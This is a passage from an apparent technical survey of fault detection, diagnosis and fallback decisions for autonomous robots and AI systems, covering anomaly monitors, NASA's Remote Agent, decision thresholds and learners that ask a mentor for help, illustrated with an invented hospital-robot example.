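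Out-of-distribution detection tests whether the current input resembles the training data or other data from normal operation. For example, *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a detector that converts each camera image into a list of numbers and finds the closest match among stored images from normal runs. If even the closest match differs too much, the detector raises an alarm. It can react to an object covering a door handle even if no one foresaw that obstruction.

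But a system that looks for unfamiliar scenes may react to harmless ones and miss dangers that look familiar. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, reports experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a program learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then tested ways for the program to recognise when to hand over to a more capable player. Two established kinds of detector, an ensemble of models and a method called SVDD that learns a boundary around normal data, did no better than handing over at random. A simpler rule, handing over when the program's preferred action had a low probability, did better. Plaut suggests that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually test.

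In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) studied semantic anomalies, which are scenes that combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. For instance, a Tesla mistook unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck for working signals. The car had correctly identified the objects as traffic lights, so a check on the object detector might find nothing wrong.

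One monitor turns each camera image into a written list of objects and where they are, such as a traffic light on a truck. A language model then checks whether anything in the list could mislead the car. In a driving simulator, the monitor caught 92% of 50 semantic anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations. SCOD, which estimates the object detector's uncertainty, caught 30% with a 7% false alarm rate. A detector based on visual similarity to normal scenes caught 48% with a 21% false alarm rate.

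The 92% detection rate is less impressive than it looks because the experimenters counted a single alarm at any time while an anomaly was in view as a detection, but counted false alarms separately for each observation. At two observations a second, a monitor that went off at random on 22% of observations would also catch about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The comparison with the visual-similarity detector is more convincing, since the language model caught nearly twice as many anomalies with almost the same false-alarm rate. Many of the model's errors came from inaccurate written descriptions. When the experimenters supplied accurate descriptions, it caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

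The results reversed when Elhafsi and colleagues tested for ordinary mistakes by the object detector. The language model caught 9% of them and SCOD caught 80%, and both had false alarm rates above 40%. The tilted scanner is more like these mistakes than like a traffic light on a truck. The description "clear corridor ahead" contains nothing abnormal for a language model to detect, so this kind of monitor can supplement sensor checks but can't replace them.

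### A fast check followed by a slow one

A language model may also take too long to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) splits the work into two stages, roughly noticing an anomaly and judging whether it is a problem. First, a small language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which the monitor compares with stored examples from normal operation. If the scene is unusual enough, a larger model reasons about whether the robot should change course. While the larger model reasons, the robot moves in a way that keeps its prepared fallbacks possible, often by slowing down.

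The threshold was set so that 95% of the normal examples fell below it, which makes the other 5% false alarms. The fast check can run 20 times a second, so if the errors were independent, there would be one false alarm a second on average. Errors in successive scenes are likely to be related, so the true rate could be quite different, and a designer would need to measure it on whole trips.

For the slow stage, they tested language models on written descriptions of unusual situations facing an air taxi. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous situations and 10% of the harmless ones. In 500 simulated drone flights, their system always reached the fallback the language model had chosen. A planner that kept fallbacks available but didn't allow for the time the model took to reason reached it in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a fallback only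 after the danger was confirmed reached it in 15%. The flight percentages don't measure whether the model chose well.

The simulation allowed the larger model 1.5 seconds to answer. In timing tests with the drone's onboard computer, the small model took about 0.03 seconds, but step-by-step answers from GPT-4 over the internet took an average of 19 seconds. GPT-3.5 took about 3 seconds. Newer models may well be faster, but the designer still needs a dependable upper limit on response time, because the guarantee that a fallback remains possible holds only if the answer arrives in time.

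### Monitors for robots with learned policies

Several recent monitors do not have to wait for a large model. *RC-NF* (2026) describes one that learns how the robot and the objects around it move during successful demonstrations and raises an alarm when their motion becomes improbable. *MAIA* (2026) describes another that uses camera images, planned actions and measured forces to predict how contact with an object should develop.

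*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) monitors a robot arm through the internal signals of the policy that controls it. A linear formula, trained on successful runs, uses these signals to estimate what fraction of the task remains. During a new run, the monitor compares this estimate with the fraction that remains after the same time in an average successful run. If a task normally takes 20 seconds and the formula estimates after 10 seconds that 80% remains instead of the expected 50%, the robot is 30 percentage points behind. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind. This gap is again a residual, but it uses a learned measure of progress instead of a physical model. It can show that the robot is late, but not whether the cause is a failed gripper or a person in the way.

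They compared this monitor with about ten others in simulation. With thresholds set to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs, it had detected 19% of the failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end. SAFE-LSTM, a monitor trained on failed runs as well as successful ones, had detected 37% by halfway and 72% by the end. Many failures would therefore be detected late or not at all.

Half of the test runs were failures, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If a robot failed on 1 run in 100, and its monitor caught 64% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of successful runs, only about 11% of its alarms would signal actual failures.

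The results were less consistent on a real arm than in simulation. Bhardwaj and colleagues scored each monitor by how often it rated a moment of failure as more suspicious than a moment of success, so guessing would score 0.5. One image-based detector scored 0.86 in simulation but between 0.40 and 0.67 on six real tasks. The progress monitor scored 0.87 on stacking blocks but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the pouring score was low because spilling a few beans barely changes the image and can happen even when the robot's actions look normal. The scores are uncertain because there were only 20 runs per task, but a good result in simulation is weak evidence that a monitor will work on a real robot.

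### When the monitor fails

A monitor can fail, and a broken monitor that reports "normal" looks the same as a working one when nothing is wrong. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, found such a failure while testing a model that checks driving video for hazards. Engineers often compress such models to make them faster, by storing their numbers less precisely. The model detected 51 of 66 hazards with 16-bit numbers, but only 7 with a 4-bit format called NF4.

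Other measurements gave little warning. The same 4-bit format had done slightly better than an 8-bit version on still images. On video, the 4-bit version was slightly faster than the 16-bit version and more accurate overall, at 69% against 60%. Most of the video segments contained no hazard, so a model that labeled nearly everything normal was usually right. An engineer who checked only speed and accuracy might have installed the 4-bit version as an improvement.

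Even the 16-bit version raised false alarms on 84 of 180 normal segments, and only 38% of its alarms were real. Runwal and colleagues set targets that at least 80% of alarms should be real and that the model should catch at least 90% of hazards. They say it meets the 80% target, but their figure of 83% comes from still images of road damage. They also say the model must not be a car's only safety layer until it catches enough hazards.

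They recommend waiting for several alarms in a row before the car responds, which would filter out momentary mistakes. This helps less than a second independent monitor would, because their five-second video segments overlap, so consecutive alarms may come from the same misleading frames. They also recommend a watchdog timer, which detects when the model takes too long to answer. It would catch a crashed model, but not the 4-bit version, which gave wrong answers without delay.

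In *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents*, Dannenhauer proposes that an agent should also have expectations about its planning and other internal processes, such as expecting to find an explanation whenever it detects a discrepancy in the world. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a car that stops much sooner than expected because of a mechanical fault. If the car can't explain the discrepancy, its model of its own brakes may be wrong. This check runs only after the agent detects a discrepancy, so it can't expose a monitor that never reports one.

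A more direct test is to give the monitor faulty readings that it should detect. Before each shift, while parked at the dock, the hospital robot could add 3 centimetres to good readings recorded from its front scanner and feed them to the monitor. If the monitor doesn't raise an alarm, the robot should stay at the dock.

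## Working out what has failed and what still works

When the hospital robot's two scanners disagree about the trolley, the alarm shows only that something is wrong. To choose its next action, the robot has to determine whether it can still brake, detect what is behind it and send a message. A repair technician needs to find out whether a passing bed or a worn screw tilted the front scanner, but the robot doesn't, because it can't rely on that scanner in either case. As before, all the hospital numbers are invented.

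An agent can keep such a list without looking for causes. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023) describes an agent that records whether each action had its expected effect. In its example, a patrolling robot tries to drive from waypoint 0 to waypoint 1, but an obstacle keeps diverting it to waypoint 3. After enough recent failures, the agent stops treating the action as a way to reach waypoint 1. It then uses its records to work out what the action does now, and repairs the plans that relied on it. The records cover only a fixed number of recent actions, so occasional failures over a long period don't trigger this change.

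Identifying faults from repeated failures suits abilities that the robot uses often and can safely fail at. It is a bad way to learn about brakes, because the robot would have to fail to stop several times. For brakes and radio, the robot needs either a deliberate test, such as sending the ward's computer a message and checking for an acknowledgement, or a way to reason about the parts that each ability depends on.

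### Finding the smallest sets of suspects

Consistency-based diagnosis uses a model of how the parts behave when they work. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) sets out the general theory. A set of parts assumed to have failed is a diagnosis if the model and the observations are consistent with every other part working.

A conflict is a set of parts that cannot all be working. The hospital robot's scanners measure 4 metres and 2 metres to the same spot, so the conflict is {front scanner, rear scanner}. Every diagnosis must include at least one part from every conflict. The smallest diagnoses are therefore that only the front scanner is faulty or that only the rear scanner is faulty. Faults in both scanners would also explain the readings.

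To tell these diagnoses apart, the robot needs a measurement that would differ between them. A low cabinet against a wall is a better target than a bare wall, because a tilted beam passes over the cabinet, while the tilt barely changes the distance to a bare wall. According to the robot's map and estimated position, the front of the cabinet is 3 metres away and the wall is half a metre behind that. The robot turns slowly on the spot until its front scanner faces the cabinet, and measures 3.5 metres.

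The front scanner and the position estimate now can't both be right, which gives a second conflict, {front scanner, position estimate}.

| Faulty parts | Explains the trolley readings | Explains the cabinet reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Front scanner | Yes | Yes |
| Rear scanner | Yes | No |
| Position estimate | No | Yes |
| Rear scanner and position estimate | Yes | Yes |

The minimal diagnoses are now the front scanner alone, or the rear scanner and the position estimate together. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) states the general rule that the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. A hitting set contains at least one part from each conflict. If each part independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, a fault in the front scanner alone is about 1,000 times as likely as faults in both the rear scanner and the position estimate.

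De Kleer and Williams (1987) describe a program that chooses the measurement that best separates the most probable diagnoses, and repeats this until one highly probable diagnosis remains. They assume that measuring has no effect on the faulty device and that a quantity keeps its value once measured. Both assumptions can be wrong for a robot in a corridor. Turning to take a measurement may shake a loose scanner back into place, and a porter may move a trolley between two readings. The robot may also hit someone as it turns.

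The search also grows quickly. A robot with 30 parts has 30 possible single faults, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Stern, Kalech and colleagues note that methods based on conflicts have to solve two NP-hard problems, for which no known method is fast in every case. Many programs therefore don't search exhaustively. Reiter's original procedure could also miss some diagnoses, until Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson corrected it. If a diagnosis is missed, the robot may keep relying on the part that has failed.

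### Livingstone on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA tried this kind of diagnosis on Deep Space 1, a spacecraft it had launched the year before to test new technologies. A program called Remote Agent took control of several systems, including the camera and the ion engine. It had three main components: a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis engine called Livingstone (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, *Remote Agent Experiment*, 2000).

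Livingstone's model listed the working and failed states of each component. A power switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. When the executive commanded a switch to turn off, Livingstone predicted that the current would fall to zero. If a sensor still reported a current, Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of states that fitted the readings, such as a stuck switch or a broken sensor. It then used the same model to find the easiest recovery, which might be to repeat the command.

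The engineers modelled only distinctions that affected the recovery or the later operation of the spacecraft. A switch may stick because its driver circuit has failed or because too much current has welded it shut, but Livingstone did not need to distinguish these causes if the remedy was the same. Most components also had an "unknown" state that was consistent with any behaviour, so Livingstone could conclude that a component had failed even if nobody had foreseen how.

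The experimenters simulated four failures by feeding the software false readings:

- The camera's power switch stuck on. When repeated attempts to turn it off failed, Remote Agent made a new plan that left the camera on.
- An electronics unit stopped communicating, and Remote Agent restored it with a reset.
- A sensor gave a wrong reading. Livingstone correctly blamed the sensor and not the device it was measuring.
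- A thruster valve stuck closed. Livingstone narrowed the fault to a pair of valves from an error in the spacecraft's orientation. Switching to a different control mode would work whichever valve had stuck, so Remote Agent switched without finding out.

The most serious problem came on the second morning, when Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule because two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other. According to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from JPL, which managed the mission, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing this bug. They stopped the experiment after meeting about 70% of its objectives.

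Three days later, they ran a new six-hour scenario to cover the rest. They had written a fix for the bug, but the mission's managers decided not to install it because it had not been tested enough. In this second run, a sensor value got lost on its way to Remote Agent, so the program's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. The error did no harm. Bernard and colleagues say that resending the values at regular intervals would have prevented it.

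According to JPL's release, Remote Agent supplied a list of possible reasons for the timing bug. Bernard and colleagues write that engineers gathered information from the spacecraft and traced the problem to a flaw in the code. Livingstone's models covered the spacecraft's hardware, so it could not diagnose a deadlock in the executive. The hospital robot has the same weakness if its model includes the scanners but not the software that combines their readings.

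NASA judged that the experiment had met all its objectives. That is good evidence that the method can run on a real spacecraft, but weaker evidence that it can handle faults its designers didn't choose. Five years later, a successor called Livingstone 2 was running on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. According to Nextgov's *NASA software finds satellite problems* (2004), the software had so far detected only simulated faults, and recovery without human help was still a goal.

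### A common language for goals and operating conditions

After a fault, an ability may still work, but only under certain conditions. Schermerhorn and Scheutz's *Using Logic to Handle Conflicts between System, Component, and Infrastructure Goals* (2010) describes a robot that represents such conditions in the same logical language as its goals. The language covers the orders it has received, the operating needs of its components, and the goals of its infrastructure, the software that starts, connects and replaces those components. A simple inference program can then find contradictions between them.

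In a demonstration, the robot searched a dark building for wounded people. The operator had ordered it to keep its lights off, which the robot represented as ¬on(light) (¬ means "not"). The experimenters then sabotaged its infrared camera. The infrastructure couldn't restart the camera, so it substituted an ordinary one, which needed light. When the robot tried to search the next room, its vision software requested on(light), which contradicted the order. The robot explained the conflict and asked the operator what to do. The operator cancelled the order, and the robot turned on its light and searched the room.

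If the infrastructure had replaced the camera without representing its need for light, the robot might have searched the room in the dark and reported that nobody was there. Its list of abilities would have included sight, although it could see only with the light on.

The vision software was already measuring the light level while the robot was in the hallway, but the robot didn't report the conflict until it needed the camera. Schermerhorn and Scheutz chose to delay the report to avoid interrupting a busy operator over a problem that might never matter. The hospital robot should check the conditions on its safety abilities earlier, while it still has alternatives. For example, it may be able to rely on its rear scanner only when driving in reverse, and the hospital may forbid reversing in public corridors. Expressing both restrictions in a shared language would reveal the contradiction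 before the robot set off.

The evidence is a single demonstration in which operating requirements were written out only for the vision component. The robot continued its task, so the demonstration concerns recovery rather than a switch to a safety goal.

### Planning tests to narrow down the fault

Livingstone based most of its conclusions on commands that the spacecraft was already carrying out. *Self-Debugging Robots*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, describes a robot that also plans actions to gather evidence. A graph links checks, such as whether the wheels turn as commanded, to the systems they depend on and then to possible problems, such as a jammed wheel. When a check fails, the robot follows the links to a set of possible problems. Where possible, it chooses a test that bears on about half of them, because either result then rules out about half, so three ideal tests would narrow eight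 equally likely problems to one.

They tested this on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, a depth camera in its head and a laser scanner in its base. In the first of four demonstrations, something covered the camera, so the robot detected obstacles everywhere and couldn't move. It held its gripper in front of the camera and didn't see it, so either the camera or the arm could be at fault. Then it moved the gripper in front of the laser scanner, which detected it, so the arm was working. No available test could distinguish a broken camera from a covered one. The robot had a remedy only for a covered camera, so it swept its arm across the camera, cleared the obstruction and resumed its trip.

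In another demonstration, sweeping in front of a blocked laser scanner didn't help. The robot concluded that the scanner was broken, ignored its data and continued much more slowly with the head camera. It also coped with a blocked camera and a slow wheel at the same time. When the experimenters triggered its emergency stop, every test that required movement failed. The robot couldn't identify the cause, but it recognized that it couldn't move and called for help.

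These demonstrations cover selected faults and don't measure success rates. Thierauf and Scheutz built most of the graph by hand, and they assume the robot already knows the possible failures and their remedies. They also leave out intermittent faults, such as a loose scanner mount that could easily pass one test and fail the next.

### Restricting where and how the robot may operate

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. The hospital robot's normal domain might be corridors and lifts at up to 1.2 metres per second. After a fault, the robot needs a restricted domain, limited to the conditions it can still handle.

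In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) describe a way for designers of driverless cars to work out in advance what a car can still do after a fault. The designer lists the abilities that each operating condition requires. For each fault, the designer decides whether the car should continue normally, continue in a degraded way, or only perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stable stop. A fault can be acceptable for a short manoeuvre but unacceptable for the rest of a trip.

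Ferreira and Fallahi score each retained ability by the weakest layer it depends on:

retained ability = min(sensing, computing, communication, power, actuation)

If a car keeps 90% of its sensing and 40% of its braking, and the other layers are intact, its ability to stop for an obstacle scores 40%, because the weakest layer sets the score. An average would give 86% and obscure the loss of braking. The method also checks each direction separately, because sensors that perform well overall may leave one side of the car uncovered. The scores in the case study are illustrative, and the method is meant for comparing hardware designs, but designers could use the same reasoning to prepare a restricted domain for each fault.

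If tests show that the hospital robot's front scanner is faulty and the rear one works, the robot can see well only behind itself, so it must travel in reverse. Suppose the faulty scanner also covered the robot's left side. A person stepping out of a doorway on that side may now come into view only half a metre from the robot. To avoid a collision, the robot must be able to stop within that distance:

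stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

Here v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the deceleration. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs 1.32 metres to stop from its normal speed. At half speed it needs 0.48 metres, which just fits.

The restricted domain also excludes lifts, because the radio doesn't work in them and people may stand on the robot's blind side. If the only route to the ward is by lift, the robot can still drive but can no longer deliver the medicine.

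### When the diagnosis is ambiguous or too slow

Diagnosis must not delay an urgent response. Suppose the robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second when its scanners first disagree, and the trolley may be only 2 metres away. The robot needs 1.32 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 0.68 metres, or a little under 0.6 seconds. Testing the scanners by turning to measure a cabinet may take ten seconds. The robot should therefore act on the shorter reading by stopping, and run its tests afterwards.

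Remote Agent had much more time. Its planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan, and the spacecraft could wait in standby during that time. Even so, the engineers kept the spacecraft's conventional fault protection software as a backup. If Remote Agent didn't resolve a failure quickly enough, that software would shut Remote Agent down and handle the failure. A hospital robot could likewise have a simple timer that stops the wheels if the diagnosis is late.

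While the diagnosis is ambiguous, the robot should rely on an ability only if that ability would still work under every plausible diagnosis. As long as either scanner may be faulty, the robot should rely on neither, but it can still use its brakes and radio. It can start relying on an ability again once tests show that the parts needed for it work. Further tests are worthwhile only if the result could change what the robot does. Remote Agent didn't need to identify which thruster valve had stuck, because the same response worked for either one.

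If the robot applied this rule to every conceivable diagnosis, it would have no abilities left, so the designer has to decide which diagnoses are too unlikely to matter. The cutoff depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis could do. After the cabinet test, there is still about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the front scanner is fine and that the rear scanner and position estimate are wrong. If relying on a faulty scanner for the rest of the trip carries a 15% risk of a collision, this possibility alone adds a collision risk of 1.5 in 10,000. That exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000 for a delivery, so being 99.9% certain of the diagnosis isn't enough.

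The robot could settle the matter by turning until its rear scanner faces the cabinet. A reading of 3 metres would match the map, which would be an unlikely coincidence if both the rear scanner and the position estimate were wrong.

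## Deciding when to give up the task

Tests can change the probability that the front scanner is faulty, but they rarely show for certain whether it is. The hospital robot therefore has to decide how likely a fault must be before it gives up the delivery. That depends on how bad a collision would be compared with a lost delivery, and on whether the robot has time to learn more. As before, all the hospital numbers are invented.

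### A threshold for switching

Let p be the probability that the fault is real. If it is, carrying on has a chance h of harming someone, and the fallback of creeping to the wall has a smaller chance r. Harm costs H, and abandoning the task costs S. Assume for now that neither choice does any harm if the scanner is fine. The expected costs are:

carrying on: p × h × H

switching: p × r × H + S

Switching is cheaper when:

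p > S ÷ ((h − r) × H)

Suppose h is 0.2, r is 0.02, H is 10,000 points and S is 50. The threshold is then 50 ÷ 1,800, or about 2.8%.

Because faults are rare, the chance of a fault after an alarm from the monitor described earlier is only 4.5%. That is still above the threshold, so the robot should stop even though the alarm is probably false. If the monitor's false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 5%, the chance of a fault after an alarm drops to 1.9%, which is below the threshold, so the robot should continue its task.

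| Expected cost in points | Alarm means 4.5% | Alarm means 1.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | 90 | 38 |
| Switch | 59 | 54 |

Only the ratio of S to H affects the threshold. With these values, one collision is as bad as 200 abandoned deliveries. If the hospital considered a collision 100 times worse, the threshold would drop to 0.028% and the robot should stop after either alarm.

Like any weighted sum, the rule allows more danger when more deliveries are at stake. With twenty deliveries on board, S becomes 1,000 and the threshold rises to 56%. A limit on risk prevents this. With a 1.9% chance of a fault, the collision risk of carrying on is 38 in 10,000, which is above the earlier limit of 1 in 10,000, so the robot would have to stop after either alarm. A hospital with such a strict limit would need the formula mainly for lesser harms, such as scraped walls.

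### What the formula leaves out

The most important omission is the danger of stopping when nothing is wrong. A porter might push a bed into a robot that has stopped in a busy corridor. If the chance of such harm is f, switching costs a further (1 − p) × f × H, and the threshold becomes:

p > (f + S ÷ H) ÷ (h − r + f)

If f is 1%, the threshold rises from 2.8% to 7.9%, and the 4.5% alarm no longer justifies stopping. Even an f of about 1 in 300 would reverse the decision, because most alarms are false and the robot runs this risk at nearly every stop.

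The formula also assumes that the fallback is safer than carrying on. If the robot needs its front scanner to find the wall, r may be as large as h. In that case, that fallback isn't justified, however likely a fault is, and the designer has to provide another one.

S can also vary. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine and abandoning the delivery loses 2,000 points, the threshold exceeds 100%, so the robot would never stop. The loss is smaller if a nurse can fetch the medicine from the stopped robot.

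The robot may have more than two options. Suppose driving at half speed loses 10 points through delay and reduces h to 0.05. At a 4.5% chance of a fault, the expected loss from slowing down is 32.5 points, less than from either carrying on or stopping. The robot should carry on below about 0.7%, slow down between 0.7% and 13%, and stop above 13%. If a designer compares only carrying on with stopping, the robot will give up too many deliveries.

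### Waiting for more evidence

The robot can also put off the choice if it can check the second, independent monitor described earlier. A second alarm would raise the chance of a fault to 69%, and silence would lower it to about 0.2%. A robot that stops only after a second alarm loses about 16 points on average, compared with 59 if it stops at once. The second check is therefore worth up to 43 points.

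But the robot may have to keep driving while it waits. In this example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision during the check, given a real fault, is below about 9%. The robot can wait in an empty corridor but not with a trolley 2 metres ahead. It also shouldn't wait if it is about to pass the last safe place to stop.

If new evidence keeps arriving, the robot faces the same choice repeatedly. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies it to a small language model that can hand its task to a larger, more expensive one. After each token (a word or part of a word), a program updates its estimate, b, of the chance that the small model will succeed. It bases the estimate on signals such as how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens.

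A simple rule compares handing over now with letting the small model finish. Let q be the larger model's chance of success, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer, κ the cost of each token and n the number of tokens left. Handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L and finishing costs nκ + (1 − b)L, so the program should hand over when:

b < q − γ ÷ L + nκ ÷ L

This rule leaves out the option of producing one more token before deciding. To include it, the designer works backwards from the last token, where the rule is correct because no further evidence can arrive. At each earlier token, the designer compares the loss from handing over with the average loss from continuing for one token and choosing optimally from then on.

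Shaikh proves that the optimal rule is also a threshold on b, although the threshold can change from token to token. The loss from handing over doesn't depend on b. The loss from continuing never rises as b rises, because a higher estimate now makes higher estimates later more likely. Continuing is therefore better only above some value of b. The proof assumes that the signals are independent of each other given whether the small model will succeed, which isn't true of real text.

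In a simulation, the small model succeeded on 60% of tasks and the larger one on 90%. Each task took 40 tokens. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for handing over and 0.002 for each token. The simple rule's threshold started at about 83%, so it handed over 62% of tasks after a single token. The optimal threshold stayed between 2% and 8% until the last token, when it jumped to 75%. Because the penalty per token was small, gathering more evidence was usually worthwhile.

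| Rule | Tasks handed over | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 68% | 93.4% |
| Optimal | 40% | 96.0% |

Both rules beat the larger model's 90% only because the simulated larger model did as well on hard tasks as on easy ones. When Shaikh multiplied the penalty for each token by ten, the optimal threshold was near 100% for the first 20 tokens, so the program would hand over almost at once. A moving hospital robot is more like this case, because every second of driving adds to the risk of a collision.

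The estimate of success also has to be accurate. Shaikh proves that, at the simple threshold, errors in the estimate increase the loss from a decision by at most L times the average error, where L is the loss from a wrong answer. If the estimates are off by 5 percentage points on average and L is 1, the added loss is at most 0.05. In the simulation, Shaikh gave 30% of the failing tasks the signals of successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the program handed over fewer tasks because these failing tasks now looked safe.

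The simulation doesn't establish Shaikh's conclusion that improving the estimates matters more than improving the decision rule. With the same estimates, the optimal rule had a lower total loss per task, including wrong answers, than the simple rule (0.151 versus 0.195).

Shaikh also tested two real models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. A program that handed a task to the larger model whenever b fell below 50% solved 74.7%. It handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and used about as many tokens as the small model working alone. Letting the small model finish before deciding took about 40% more tokens to reach similar accuracy.

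This modestly supports handing over early. Shaikh counted tokens from both models equally, although the larger model's tokens take more computing, so the true saving is uncertain. The estimates were also poor early on, scoring 0.51 at the start and 0.76 by the end on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The program used one fixed threshold throughout, so the test provides no evidence about which rule is best.

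### Why returning needs a lower threshold

In Shaikh's model, handing over is final, whereas the hospital robot can return to its delivery. If the robot both stops and resumes at a threshold of 2.8%, an estimate that wavers between 2% and 4% will make it stop and start repeatedly.

The costs themselves justify two thresholds. Suppose that 10 of the 50 points for abandoning the task are for interrupting a nurse, and the other 40 are for the lost delivery. Once the robot has reached the wall and the nurse has come, those 10 points are spent, and so is the risk of getting to the wall. Staying there costs 40 more points. Restarting costs, say, 10 points for clearing a path, plus the risk of a collision. The robot should therefore resume only if:

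p × 0.2 × 10,000 + 10 < 40

This gives a threshold of 1.5%. Between 1.5% and 2.8%, the robot should continue whatever it is already doing. Hysteresis is the engineering term for this dependence on the previous state. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 works the same way.

The robot should also distinguish a low probability of a fault from a lack of new evidence. For instance, a tilted scanner facing a bare wall may raise no alarms.

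### Asking a mentor before doing irreversible harm

These rules require the robot to estimate roughly how dangerous each action is. In an unfamiliar situation it may have no basis for an estimate, and it can't safely get one by trial and error. Plaut gives the example of a choice between two unknown actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to none. A learner can't tell them apart without trying one, and it can't undo a bad choice. Some theorists therefore give the learner a mentor, a person or trusted program that it can ask what to do.

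*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a learner that ranks possible models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, β, such as 95%. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models. If every plan has a worst-case reward of zero, it defers to a mentor. It also draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and defers if the mentor's reward in that world would be sufficiently higher than its own worst-case reward.

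One kind of pessimistic learner can ask a mentor to choose its action. Proofs show that this learner eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the probability of asking falls to zero. They also show that, if the learner is pessimistic enough, it probably never causes an event that hasn't happened before, unless the mentor chooses the action. The designer doesn't have to name the event in advance.

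For any such event, say the robot falling down a staircase, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until the event happens and gives zero reward from then on. As long as the robot has never fallen, its experience can't rule this model out. If β is high enough, the learner includes the model, so any plan that causes a fall has a worst-case reward of zero. The learner then either chooses another plan or asks.

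The probability that the learner respects this precedent throughout its life is at least:

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

Here w is the probability that the learner initially assigns to the true model, and c × w is the probability that it assigns to the model with the disastrous fall. If w is 1% and c is 0.1, a β of 99.99% guarantees at least a 90% chance of never causing the event, and a β of 99.999% guarantees at least a 99% chance.

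The guarantee holds only if the true model is among those the learner considers and a program can recognise the event from the learner's record of actions and observations. It therefore doesn't cover a collision that no sensor registers. It also doesn't cover any kind of accident that has already happened. The learner avoids new events whether they are good or bad. Cohen and Hutter don't bound how long the learner takes to match the mentor, and the calculation is feasible only with very simple sets of models.

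In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead have the learner ask for help when its situation differs too much from those it has already asked about. They measure success by the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the learner's whole life, which is the product of the chances at each step. This standard is demanding because a learner that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them safely.

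The first result is that a learner that asks the mentor questions at a declining rate is, in some cases, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even though the mentor would always avoid one. In the proof, the possible situations fall into many groups, and the answer in one group gives no information about the others. If the number of groups grows faster than the number of questions, the learner must guess in most of them.

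The result is positive if the mentor's behaviour also follows a pattern that a standard learning program could learn when mistakes aren't catastrophic. In that case, the learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking falls towards zero. A standard learning program limits how often the learner differs from the mentor. Asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm when it does, because Plaut and colleagues assume that advice from a similar situation is nearly as safe as fresh advice:

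loss of safety ≤ L × distance between the two situations

In this formula, L is a constant that limits how quickly old advice becomes dangerous as situations differ.

A delivery robot could avoid catastrophe by staying at the dock, but it also has to make deliveries. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to earning reward. They compare the learner with a mentor that starts from the same place and then chooses its own actions, so if the learner breaks something at the first step, every later loss counts against it. They prove that the learner's average shortfall in reward per step and the rate at which it asks for help both fall towards zero.

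The rate of questions may fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on questions in T steps grows in proportion to T raised to the power (2n + 1) ÷ (2n + 2). Over a million steps, that factor is about 32,000 if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

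A partial failure also breaks some of their assumptions. They assume that the learner fully observes its situation and perfectly measures how much it differs from earlier ones. If a tilted scanner makes a blocked corridor look like a familiar clear one, the learner won't ask the mentor for help. They also assume that the mentor is always available, but the broken part may be the radio needed to reach the mentor.

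If no mentor is available, the learner can abstain, meaning it follows a fallback known to be safe. Plaut describes a result by Liaw and Plaut (2026) in which a learner first tries its task in familiar situations and gradually moves to less familiar ones. Its average shortfall from the best possible behaviour approaches zero if rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar and situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The result assumes that abstaining is always harmless, so it too leaves out the danger of stopping.

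### Rewards for carrying on and for calling

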